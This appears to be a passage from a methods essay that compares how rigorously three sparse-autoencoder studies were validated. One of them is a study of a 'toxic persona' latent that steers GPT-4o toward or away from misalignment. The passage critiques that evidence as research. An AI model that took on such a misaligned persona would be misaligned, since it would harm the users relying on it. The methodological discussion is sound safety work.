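| Test | Neutrino network | Persona features | Hypotheses about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Separate events for discovery, validation and interventions | Partial: some of the 179 later prompts were new | Prediction on new texts takes the place of steering |
| Steering | Yes, by writing and rescaling activations | Yes, in both directions | Not applicable |
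| Ablation | Yes | — | Not applicable |
| Matched null | Matched events, and 20 matched latents per intervention | — (good-advice models tested the activations, not the steering) | Control variables, in a later extension |
| Positive control | The uncertainty head | Misaligned models, for the grader only | Synthetic data with known answers |
| Second seed | Four SAEs | — (several fine-tuned models, but one SAE) | Not needed for a claim about text |
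| Correction for many tests | — | — | Significance tests, with large-scale testing in related work |

The neutrino study has everything in the table except a correction for multiple tests. This omission matters little because the researchers chose a handful of latents on one set of events and tested them on others, so the interventions involved few comparisons. Latent 640's effect on the uncertainty head also appeared with all four seeds. The missing correction matters more for latent 195, whose effect was small and passed the threshold with only one seed.

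The persona study has four empty cells, and the missing matched null is the most serious. Latent 10 can steer GPT-4o toward and away from misalignment, but without that null we don't know how much better it does this than the best of 1,000 arbitrary latents would. We also can't tell how much of a fine-tuned model's misbehavior depends on the latent's normal activity, because the researchers subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction instead of ablating the latent.

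With only one SAE, the division into a toxic persona and several sarcastic ones could also be partly an accident of training. The lack of a correction matters more for the weaker finalists than for latent 10, which is supported by the comparison with good-advice models and the loss on the training data.

Some tests don't apply to hypotheses about text, which limits what researchers can claim. A successful prediction on new headlines supports a claim about headlines, but not about the embedding model. It also doesn't prove that adding surprise to a headline would bring more clicks. Testing that would require editing headlines and showing the different versions to randomly chosen readers.
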